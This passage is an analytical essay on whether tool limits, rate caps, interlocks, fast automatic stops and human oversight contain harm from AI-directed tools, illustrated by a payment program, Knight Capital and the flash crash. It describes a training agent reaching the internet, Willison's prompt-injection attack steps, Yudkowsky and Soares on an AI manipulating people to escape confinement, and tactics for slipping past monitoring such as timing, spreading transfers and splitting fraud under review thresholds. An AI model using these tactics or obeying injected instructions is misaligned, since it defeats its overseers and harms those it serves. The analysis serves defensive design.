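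Repetition does not help when a model keeps making the same mistake, and voting can reduce accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes cuts the success rate to about 23%. The director also cannot correct an error it cannot detect, as with the MBP designs, or one it cannot undo, as with a payment to a thief.

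Planning is also useless when the tool cannot do what the plan requires. No sequence of commands to the payment program will open a locked door, and Urbina's drug-design model could not make the molecules it listed. A more capable director might find a laboratory willing to make them, but it would then be adding another tool to the system.

The second premise therefore holds for tools that can do the job but are unreliable or need someone to choose their commands. It doesn't hold for tools that lack the necessary ability or authority, and it is doubtful when the director gets no trustworthy feedback. An AI that breaks into computers with ordinary network software often gets better feedback than one that designs proteins, because it can see within seconds whether a login worked.

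### When the tool is smarter than its director

A tool can be more capable than its director. A beginner who copies moves from a modern chess program can beat any grandmaster, and many cheats have tried this. The beginner directs the program by deciding when to consult it and whether to play its moves, but nearly all the skill comes from the program.

Weak directors still differ in how well they use a strong tool. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), the former world champion Garry Kasparov described a 2005 tournament in which players could use any computer help they liked. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the machines to examine positions deeply, which apparently made up for their being weaker at chess than the grandmasters.

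The experiments with language models include similar cases. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the program that counted votes had no means of judging moves itself, yet it managed more than a million calls to a language model that did. During the Claude campaigns, the human operator watched the accounts, approved requests for access and occasionally told a stalled session to resume, but gave no scientific advice. Shanehsazzadeh suggests that laboratories with no expertise in computational protein design could run the same protocol. In such a laboratory, Claude would be more capable at protein design than the person directing it.

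Where the intelligence is matters less than whether some part of the system can make each decision the task requires. Adding a second chess program doesn't help if no part of the system can work out whom to pay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that an AI well short of human ability in many areas can still be hard to control if people connect it to important decisions.

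The company could have a capable AI model direct the simple payment program, or it could buy a more sophisticated program that reads invoices and chooses payees, and have a timer start it every Friday. If the same model makes the same choices with access to the same account, both systems can lose the same amount of money.

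## When a tool's limits prevent harm

No plan can make a tool do more than it is able to do. People who trust simple tools can prove this for any director, including one far more intelligent than a human.

Nobody can do harm through a tool if its **reachable set** contains no harmful state. The reachable set is the present state plus every state of the world that some sequence of commands to the tool could bring about. To find it, an engineer works out what each available command would do from the present state, then applies every command to each resulting state, and continues until no new states turn up.

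A director can act through a tool only by sending it commands, and every sequence of commands leads only to states in the reachable set. If none of those states is harmful, no sequence of commands is harmful, however intelligent the director is.

Whether a tool's limits prevent harm depends on what the tool controls. A thermostat that accepts whole degrees from 5 to 25°C has 21 settings. None of them will freeze the pipes in an empty house, but in a clinic's vaccine refrigerator, the 17 settings above 8°C would spoil the stock.

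If a harmful state is reachable, the director still has to find a path to it, and a more capable director can often find one faster. A six-digit safe has a million possible codes, so a director guessing blindly needs about 500,000 tries on average, but one that suspects the owner used a birthday may need only a few. Other harmful states take no searching, as when a single command to the payment program sends $1,000 to a thief.

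The more capable system can also do harm by sending no commands, if people depend on the tool. For example, a tenant who relies on a payment program can be evicted if the system never directs the program to pay the rent.

### How much control a set of commands gives

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, illustrated the same limit with a game. One player, the source of disturbance, picks a row in a table of letters. The other, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet. In one of Ashby's tables, the regulator can get an *a* whichever row the opponent picks, but can get a *b* in only some rows and can never get a *c*, because the table has none.

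Ashby then asked how steady a regulator can keep the outcome if no column contains the same letter twice, so that one move never gives the same outcome against two different disturbances. With *r* rows (disturbances) and *c* columns (moves), there must be at least *r/c* different outcomes. A regulator with three moves facing nine disturbances therefore cannot reduce the number of outcomes below three. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety".

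According to the law, a director with few commands cannot keep a changing situation just as it wants it. This does not make simple tools safe, because disrupting something usually takes far less control than keeping it steady. An AI model that controlled only a factory's main power switch could not run the factory, but it could shut it down.

The law also applies to the people defending against a director. If they counter each harmful command individually, they need more countermoves as the range of commands grows. Ashby compared a fencer, who must watch an opponent and parry each thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell blocks many kinds of blow without any response. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn in Principia Cybernetica Web, includes this passive protection as a separate term in its formula and rejects the common claim that a regulator always needs as much variety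 as the disturbances it faces. A spending cap works like the shell because it blocks any transfer over the limit, and nobody has to work out who ordered it or why.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a way to measure how much an actor's commands can affect later states. Their formula for empowerment is:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of commands, S is what the actor senses afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how much S reveals about which commands the actor chose. The maximum is over all ways of choosing commands, and the result is in bits. If each command has one definite result, the formula simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the actor can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in a survey also titled *Empowerment*.

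A lamp with the commands "on" and "off" gives its user 1 bit, because log₂ 2 = 1. A dimmer with eight levels gives 3 bits, and an unplugged lamp gives none. If faulty wiring reverses one command in ten, the two-command lamp gives about 0.53 bits.

More command sequences do not always lead to more states. Salge and colleagues describe an actor that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions on a grid. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences, but even without walls they lead to only 61 squares, or about 5.9 bits.

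Empowerment alone is a poor measure of danger. It counts states regardless of how bad they are, so a dimmer scores higher than a fixed gun that can only fire or not fire. It also counts only what the actor can sense, so a director gains no empowerment from poisoning a river if it receives no sign of the poisoning. A safety assessment has to cover the states that matter to the people affected, whether or not the director notices them.

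The measure does help separate a tool's limits from its director's ability. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated how much influence language models actually had, rather than the most they could have had. They placed a small OpenAI model in a text-based five-by-five grid. When immovable boxes enclosed the model, it could only move between two squares, and its estimated influence was very low. The estimate rose when the model had an open route, and rose further when it could push the boxes. In separate tests with more crowded grids and taller Towers of Hanoi, the models fell further short of the theoretical maximum and earned lower rewards. The surroundings set the maximum influence, and the model's ability determined how close it came. The movable boxes also show that a barrier offers much less protection if the director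 can push it aside.

### Three settings for the payment program

Suppose the company has $5 million in its account and nobody intervenes. The payment program runs at the same speed and still has a $1,000 limit per transfer. The company is choosing between three settings.

With the first setting, the program can pay any recipient. It can send $20,000 a minute, so a thief could empty the account in 4 hours and 10 minutes just by repeating one command.

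With the second limit, the bank accepts transfers only to a fixed list of the company's own accounts. A thief who directs the program gets nothing, because the transferred money stays with the company. The program can still empty the payroll account the night before payday, or run up charges by moving money back and forth. At 25 cents a transfer, a full day of this would cost $7,200. The main drawback is that the program can no longer pay suppliers, which was its job.

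With the third, the program can pay anyone, but the bank limits it to $50,000 a day. A thief could take that much in two and a half minutes but would then have to wait until the next day, so emptying the account would take 100 days. A thief who started just before midnight could take two days' worth, $100,000, in five minutes.

| Setting | Most a thief could take in one calendar day | Most a thief could ever take | Can it pay suppliers? |
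|---|---|---|---|
| Any recipient | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Company's own accounts only | $0 | $0 | No |
| $50,000 daily cap | $50,000 | $5 million, after 100 days | Yes, up to the cap |

None of these maximums depends on how capable the directing system is. Capability matters most under the daily cap, because taking the full $5 million requires going unnoticed for 100 days. A capable AI might manage that by disguising each theft as a routine invoice, while a clumsy thief would probably attract attention in the first week. The actual loss would then depend on how quickly the company responds.

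### Ways to shrink the reachable set

The usual starting point is **least privilege**, the rule that a program or person should have only the permissions a task needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote the classic statement of the rule in 1975. If the AI model only has to check invoices, it should have no access to the payment program. If it has to pay 40 regular suppliers, the bank can restrict its payments to those accounts. The model could still overpay a real supplier, but the company would know whom to ask for the money back.

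The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, applies similar reasoning to agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. According to one of its issue briefs, the damage an agent's failure could do increases directly with the trust and permissions its user has granted. Least privilege takes effort, though, because someone has to add each new supplier to the list. A busy manager may allow payments to everyone instead.

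A **rate limit** restricts how much a tool can do in a given time. Like the daily cap, it usually delays a harmful state rather than preventing it, so someone or something must step in before that state is reached. Limits on the number of steps work similarly. In the 2025 survey *Measuring Agents in Production*, Melissa Pan and colleagues found that 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed at most ten steps before a person intervened. With the payment program, a limit of ten transfers would cap the loss at $10,000 between interventions.

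A **physical interlock** makes a dangerous action impossible unless some physical condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, has switches that cut the power when the door opens, whatever its control program is doing. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for safety checks that hardware had performed on an earlier model, the Therac-20. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that the Therac-20 had one of the same software errors, but in that machine the error only blew fuses.

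These limits don't help much if the director can change them. An AI model can get past the payment program's daily cap if it can edit the file that contains the cap or persuade a manager to raise it.

It can also be hard to work out who might eventually gain which permission. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no procedure can always answer that question when programs can pass permissions to one another under flexible enough rules. Such procedures exist for simple enough rules. Engineers therefore have a good reason to keep a tool's permissions simple as well as few.

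### When people and machines react to the output

Critics of the proof reply that a tool's effects extend beyond its own actions. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The account could only publish short messages, but people and automated trading programs reacted to the post, and US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes. Prices recovered once the news agency denied the report.

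The payment program has the same problem on its safest setting. If it moves all the money out of the payroll account, the bank may reject the wage payments, and some employees may miss their rent even though no money has been stolen.

Despite this reply, the proof's conclusion still follows if the reachable set includes the reactions of people and other machines. But showing that the set contains nothing harmful becomes much harder. Although an engineer can probably list what will happen at each thermostat setting, nobody can list everything that readers might do in response to every possible message.

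Reactions also give defenders more places to intervene, since a bank can question an unusual transfer and an exchange can halt trading. But these safeguards belong to the bank and the exchange, so an assessment of the tool alone would miss both them and the dangers they guard against.

### When harmless tools combine

Tools can also be dangerous together when each is fairly harmless alone. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a case involving three abilities: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker might have written, and a way to send information outside. The programmer Simon Willison warns that an attacker can use an AI model with all three to steal data. The attack works as follows:

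1. The attacker puts an instruction in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page.
2. The model may follow it, because language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the material they process.
3. The model looks up the private data and sends it to the attacker.

An attacker could email an AI assistant and ask it to forward its owner's password-reset messages. The theft fails if the assistant either cannot read private messages or cannot send anything out.

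One tool's result can be another tool's starting point, so the reachable set of tools used together can include states that none of them could reach alone. Checking each tool separately is therefore not enough. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to consider.

Willison blames part of the problem on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software, because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. A single MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI models, can also provide all three abilities. Willison's example is a server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public messages from strangers, open private code and publish changes that revealed what the code contained.

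This example partly supports the view that limiting a tool prevents harm. Willison reports that companies fixed most of the known attacks promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This reduced what an attacker could do without having to make the model better at recognising tricks. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. But a company can close routes only in its own product, so it can't protect users who combine that product with other tools.

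Removing one of the three abilities prevents this kind of data theft, but not every kind of harm. An instruction hidden in an invoice could still make the model pay a fraudster, even if the model had no access to private data.

### When a blocked director goes another way

A determined director that can't use one tool may look for another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction, make this point in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with no body could pay, blackmail, trick or ask people to act for it, much as some crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. It could also take control of robots by hacking them or deceiving their operators, or a company might deliberately put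 it in charge of robots. They think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of human helpers with access to a biology laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with cases in which AI models influenced people without trying to. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, many users demanded it back. In another case, something a language model had written led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

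These cases show that text from an AI can move large numbers of people. They are weaker evidence that an AI could get particular people to carry out a particular plan, which takes far more control. The comparison with crime bosses is also imperfect, because those bosses usually had loyal followers and money before they went to prison, and most prisoners don't run criminal organizations. But a director needs only a few willing helpers, and persistence can work, as it did for the Binance thieves when they moved on from one engineer to another.

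The reply also depends on the AI being able to communicate. Yudkowsky and Soares state this condition when they write that an AI is not really trapped "so long as it can interact with users or the wider internet". An AI with that access already has a tool with a very large reachable set. Their argument is consistent with the proof, but it undermines a company's confidence that restricting the payment program is enough. If the AI can also email the finance manager, it may be able to get the money by asking for it. Proposals to keep AI itself narrow would address this by limiting the AI that directs the tools as well as the tools.

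### The tools AI models can now use

How far a tool's limits protect people in practice depends on which tools AI models are given. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined 177,436 such tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. They came from 19,388 genuine MCP servers, which he identified among 73,338 possible entries on GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers.

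An AI model then sorted the tools into three groups according to whether they read information, analysed it or acted on something outside the model. Fourteen people each checked 100 classifications of servers or tools and agreed with the model's grouping of tools 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download figures for the 3,854 servers that had them.

Tools that act, such as by editing files, sending emails or moving money, made up 36% of the total, and their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Stein also separated narrow tools, which work with one service, from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools made up about 14% of all tools, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%.

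Most published tools are narrow, and engineers have the best chance of listing everything a tool could be used to do when it is narrow. But about half of downloads now go to tools that are much harder to check. A browser tool, for example, may be able to do almost anything its user could do on the web, so what it can do depends on which accounts are logged in.

Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Stein's figures leave out private tools, and they count one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A few servers also account for most of the downloads. On NPM, one of the two sites that supplied the figures, the top 1% of servers had 79% of the downloads. The growth in tools that take actions may therefore reflect the popularity of a few browser and computer-control programs more than a change across the field.

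Stein estimated the stakes of each tool by matching it to an occupation and using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most tools that take actions supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Relatively few supported high-stakes ones, and those usually helped with less serious parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

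Finance was the main exception. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, lists accountants and financial managers among the high-stakes occupations with more such tools than the overall pattern would predict. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of all servers in the study.

These ratings describe occupations, though, and the outcomes a tool can produce can be much worse than its rating suggests. A program that edits files is rated medium-stakes, but it can do great damage if the files include a hospital's only copy of its patient records. A payment tool with a low cap, on the other hand, may be less dangerous than its connection to finance implies.

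AI models increasingly help write the tools as well. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. A director that can write and run code may be able to build a tool that nobody gave it, which weakens any safeguard based on a list of approved tools. But writing a program doesn't by itself give the director new authority. If the bank accepts transfers only to the company's own accounts, it will refuse transfers to other accounts from a new payment program just as it did from the old one, unless the director also finds a way to change the bank's rules.

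## Whether people can react in time

If a tool's limits still allow it to reach a harmful state, people can prevent the harm by stopping it first. The third premise of the opposing argument is that they may be too slow. Wiener argued this in 1960, in the article that Samuel answered, and his argument does not depend on the machine being clever.

Wiener observed that, within a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people and carry out the details more precisely. They can therefore outdo people at a task without exceeding human intelligence. He accepted that people may always be able to work out eventually what a machine they built is doing, but their criticism comes too late if the machine has already finished. He gave the example of a car that may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels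 about 42 metres before touching the brake.

Wiener considered people who could stop a machine but do not know when they should. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the body sends no information about its position. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. The boy would have known that something was wrong, and a remedy existed, but the search would have taken too long.

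In another of Wiener's examples, the harm builds slowly. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible might bankrupt its owner, because the owner learns only after six months of unsaleable bottles that production should have stopped. Whether people can react in time depends on how fast the damage builds up compared with how fast they find out and act. Wiener advised people to be quite sure of a machine's purpose before starting it if it acts too quickly and irrevocably for them to intervene.

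### What a delay costs

A simple formula makes the comparison:

loss = the smaller of S and r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

Here S is the total at stake, r is the damage per minute, and the response time consists of t₁ for noticing, t₂ for deciding and t₃ for stopping.

Suppose a thief directs the payment program, which sends $20,000 a minute from an account holding $5 million. The company takes ten minutes to notice, four to decide and two to stop the program, and loses $320,000 in those 16 minutes. With the $50,000 daily cap, the bank stops the payments after two and a half minutes, before anyone at the company notices. Without the cap, the staff would have to notice, decide and stop the program in that time to keep the loss as small.

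| Arrangement | Damage per minute | Response time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment program, no cap | $20,000 | 16 minutes | $320,000 |
| The same, with staff who react twice as fast | $20,000 | 8 minutes | $160,000 |
| The same, with a $50,000 daily cap | $20,000 until the cap | 16 minutes | $50,000 |
| Thief typing each transfer into the bank's website | $500 | 16 minutes | $8,000 |
| Payment program, no cap, over a weekend | $20,000 | 60 hours | $5 million |

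The formula applies only when damage accumulates at a steady rate, which it doesn't for anything that copies itself. If a malicious program starts on one computer and the number of infected machines doubles every minute, it reaches 65,536 machines after 16 minutes and more than a million after 20. The extra four minutes multiply the damage by 16, whereas they would add only a quarter to the damage from the payment program.

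### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. That is roughly $10 million a minute, or 500 times the rate of the payment program. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the company.

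Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the software without retesting the old function.

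On August 1, a setting meant to turn on the new code instead turned on the old function on the eighth server. The function then kept sending orders, with no signal to stop. The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, so they spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and stopping the router. The trades appeared in an account that also held trades from other sources, which made the cause hard to trace. The main monitoring program ran late when trading was heavy and did not display the limits staff were supposed to enforce. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technical staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed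 the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

They had missed an earlier chance. From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error with the old function. But Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. If the unwanted positions had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. No person could have reacted that quickly, but an automatic cut-off could have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

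### The flash crash

The other well-documented case is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on the crash that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash*.

At 2:32 p.m. on a day when markets were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how fast it had to sell. When volume rose, the program sent more sell orders, CNNMoney (2010) reported. Its own sales added to the volume, as did automated traders that bought and resold the contracts. Earlier that year, when people handled part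 of the selling, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

The price of the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, offers to buy it had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The fall spread to shares, and the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was almost back to where it had started. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the pause led to the recovery by letting traders enter and change orders. CME Group had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and nobody can test whether the price would have recovered without the pause. But Kirilenko and colleagues, who had no such interest, also recommended wider use of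 short pauses.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares went on falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some safeguards may have deepened the fall, though they were sensible for each firm that used them. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, many trading firms had set their software to hold back when prices moved sharply, and this left fewer buyers.

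### What a capable director would add

Knight's router repeated one mistake, and the mutual fund's program followed one rule about volume. No capable AI directed either program. The two cases show that ordinary automation can act faster than people can react, and they probably understate what a directed system could do, because neither program took steps to avoid being stopped.

The response time is fixed in the formula, but a director can lengthen it, most easily by choosing when to act. A thief who starts the payment program on a Friday evening may have until Monday morning, far longer than it takes to empty the account.

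A director can also spread its actions out. Suppose the company has the $50,000 daily cap and checks its bank statement once a month. A thief who sends $20,000 a day, disguised as ordinary invoices, never reaches the cap and has taken $600,000 after 30 days. That is almost twice what the fast thief took with no cap. As with the bottle factory, the damage builds slowly, but people take even longer to discover it. A company that watches only for sudden bursts of payments is therefore protected only against the faster thief.

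If the bank blocks only one recipient, a system directing the program in real time can switch to another account. If the company then needs another 16 minutes to find the second account, an uncapped program sends another $320,000. Similarly, the Binance thieves kept partial control of a wallet after withdrawals were suspended.

Directing a tool takes time, too. An AI model that studies the result of every transfer before ordering the next may work more slowly than a plain script, although AI models that break into computers can already plan between steps faster than human attackers. A company can also start responding before any damage is done if it notices the attacker's preparation. Binance caught the first infected computer in June, more than four months before the theft, and a better investigation then might have saved the money.

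### Slow harm and harm that people can undo

Many serious harms depend on processes that no director can speed up much. A vaccine refrigerator takes time to warm up after someone changes its setting, and a laboratory would need time to make any poison that Urbina's drug-design model proposed. Persuading a population or building a factory takes months or years. In the formula, all of these have a low rate of damage, so people may have plenty of time to react even if the AI finishes its plan in a second.

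This is a good reply for much of the physical world, provided that somebody is watching. If the refrigerator setting changes on Friday evening and the clinic reopens on Monday, the vaccines spoil even though they warm slowly. A cheap temperature alarm would help the clinic more than a faster technician. The reply also applies only to the slow part of a plan. A laboratory may need weeks to make a poison that somebody could release in a moment, so the slow production gives people time to react only if they discover the laboratory during those weeks.

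Some damage is also reversible. The flash crash erased $1 trillion on paper, but most prices were back to normal within the hour, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. To account for this, we can multiply the loss by the share that people don't recover. If the company's bank gets back 60% of the stolen $320,000, the final loss is $128,000.

But the chance of recovering stolen money often falls with time, since a thief will try to move it out of the bank's reach. Some systems offer no recall at all. A blockchain has no bank that can reverse a transfer, which is one reason Binance lost so much in a few hours. Repairing damage can also take longer than causing it. A hospital with good backups can recover deleted patient records, but it has to treat people in the meantime.

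### When a person sets the pace

In a 2012 forum discussion of tool AI, one participant gave a more general reason for confidence. A dictator advised by an extremely capable AI still has a human lifespan and thinks at human speed. Rivals can assassinate the dictator, and even a clever plan cannot unfold faster than its victims can notice and react. Another participant answered that the AI would give excellent advice on surviving assassination attempts, and that the dictator would need fewer human advisers who might turn disloyal.

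The original argument holds if the person has to carry out every step. If the AI model only advises the clerk, and the clerk types each transfer into the bank's website, the money leaves at $500 a minute instead of $20,000, which protects the company even if the clerk is the thief.

Human approval doesn't give people more time to react when one decision can start many fast actions. If a clerk approves a batch of 500 transfers with one click, the payment program sends $500,000 in 25 minutes. The company has no more time to react than if the AI had given the order itself. Most useful tools turn one decision into many fast actions, because people buy them to avoid doing each step by hand.

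The argument can also fail when the plan is slow. A dictator might spend two years appointing loyal officers, and each appointment might look ordinary. The victims would have time to react but no reason to do so until the plan was nearly complete. Others may understand what is happening but be unable to stop it. An employee who sees the payroll account emptying can do little if the finance director is on a plane and nobody else can suspend the program. People therefore have the time that the forum argument assumes only where a person carries out the steps, and they can use it only if they recognise the plan and can interrupt it.

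### Safeguards that act at machine speed

Defences can also act faster than people. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange now has a system called Velocity Logic that stops a price from moving too far too fast, according to Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025). The trading company Topstep says the system's pauses typically last 2 to 10 seconds and compares it to an airbag. In Wiener's example of the driver, an airbag would not prevent the crash, but it would reduce the harm without waiting for a decision.

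Such safeguards work best when a computer can easily measure the danger. It can easily measure how much money is spent per day or how fast a price moves, but not whether an invoice is honest. Safeguards can also block legitimate activity. A company with a $50,000 daily cap cannot pay $60,000 of genuine bills in one day, and after a few such days a manager may raise or remove the cap.

AI companies have begun to build automatic stops for the models themselves. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a research job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

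1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of a model in training. Depending on the risk, they can alert staff or pause the job themselves.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If it does not, the software refuses the request.

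The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of information used in checking permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Disabling Control Room therefore doesn't help someone who wants a job to continue, which is an improvement on an off switch that leaves jobs running when it fails.

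The payment program could send less than $12,000 in the 35 seconds after the decision to stop, but most of the response time may come before that decision. OpenAI aims to raise an alert about suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that window, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The payment program could send $600,000 in 30 minutes.

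An incident at OpenAI on September 20, 2026, before the company announced Control Room, shows how the stages can add up. An AI agent in training reached the public internet. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

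Those 162 minutes would have cost the company with the payment program $3.24 million. If a system like Control Room had worked and had received a stop order as soon as the staff member acknowledged the alert, the loss would have been about $312,000, nearly all of it from the 15 minutes before the order.

Control Room covers OpenAI's most advanced research models, and the company is extending it to other research jobs. OpenAI's public services use separate shutdown arrangements. Stan notes that a model running in many places can be harder to stop, because companies spread large models across data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and they may not control all of those centres. Halting a model's output also does not stop a script the model has already handed to a tool.

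## What human oversight can catch and what it misses

People can have plenty of time and still fail to stop a machine, as Knight Capital's staff did when they left the early warning emails unread. Even with all the time they need, people at the company with the payment program might miss a theft, or see it and do nothing.

Human oversight takes three main forms. The clerk could **approve** each transfer before it goes out. The clerk could **monitor** the record of transfers while the AI model sends them. Or someone could hold the **power to stop** the program. Each form requires different amounts of information, attention, competence and authority.

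| | Information | Attention | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | The invoice, the order and the payee's history | On every request, including the thousandth | Telling a real invoice from a fake | To refuse a payment |
| Monitoring | An up-to-date record with totals | Through long periods when nothing goes wrong | Knowing what a normal day looks like | To call someone who can step in |
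| Stopping | A warning | When the warning comes | Knowing how to stop the program and what else will stop with it | To suspend payments without asking first |

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, gives a similar list: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over them and timely intervention. It also covers auditing, which reconstructs what an AI agent did. Because an audit happens after the agent has acted, it may prevent further thefts but not the first one.

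### Why ordinary commands pass review

A careful clerk can approve every step of a fraud. Suppose a manager must examine any cleaning contract worth more than $5,000, while the clerk approves individual payments. Over two weeks, the AI model asks the clerk to approve 12 transfers averaging $800 for carpet, window and general cleaning. The transfers go to three firms, and each comes with an invoice. The same person owns all three accounts, and no cleaning is done. The company loses $9,600, and the manager never reviews the payments because there was no contract to examine.

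The clerk could have caught this by adding up the cleaning bills, checking who owned the accounts or asking whether anyone had seen a cleaner. But a request to approve one $800 payment wouldn't prompt the clerk to do any of that.

Repeated fraud is easier to catch when the clerk's chances of spotting each fake payment are independent. If the clerk had an independent 5% chance of spotting each one, the clerk would catch at least one of 50 fakes about 92% of the time. But if every payment looks genuine for the same reason, such as the clerk being unable to see who owns the accounts, a clerk who misses the first will probably miss the rest.

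*The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, describes the same problem in AI agents that drift beyond their task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies stopping them. It also cites an experiment in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Drift can therefore be detected, but someone or something has to examine the whole sequence of steps. A weekly list of payments grouped by purpose might expose the cleaning fraud better than another approval button would.

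### Bainbridge's ironies

Monitoring is often harder than approving, even though the monitor only has to step in when something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, focusing mainly on industrial plants in which a computer controlled the process and a human operator took over in abnormal conditions. Designers who considered operators unreliable automated as much as they could, then left the operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, often with little support.

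One of those tasks was to watch for rare faults. Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm works better, but somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

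Operators who have spent years watching a computer may also be out of practice when an emergency requires their skills. They need to know the current state of the plant too. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would lack their skills. The payment program's clerk knows the suppliers from years of typing payments, but a successor who has only ever clicked "approve" may not know them.

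If a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, the person checking that decision may have no good way to judge it. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task". A computer can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

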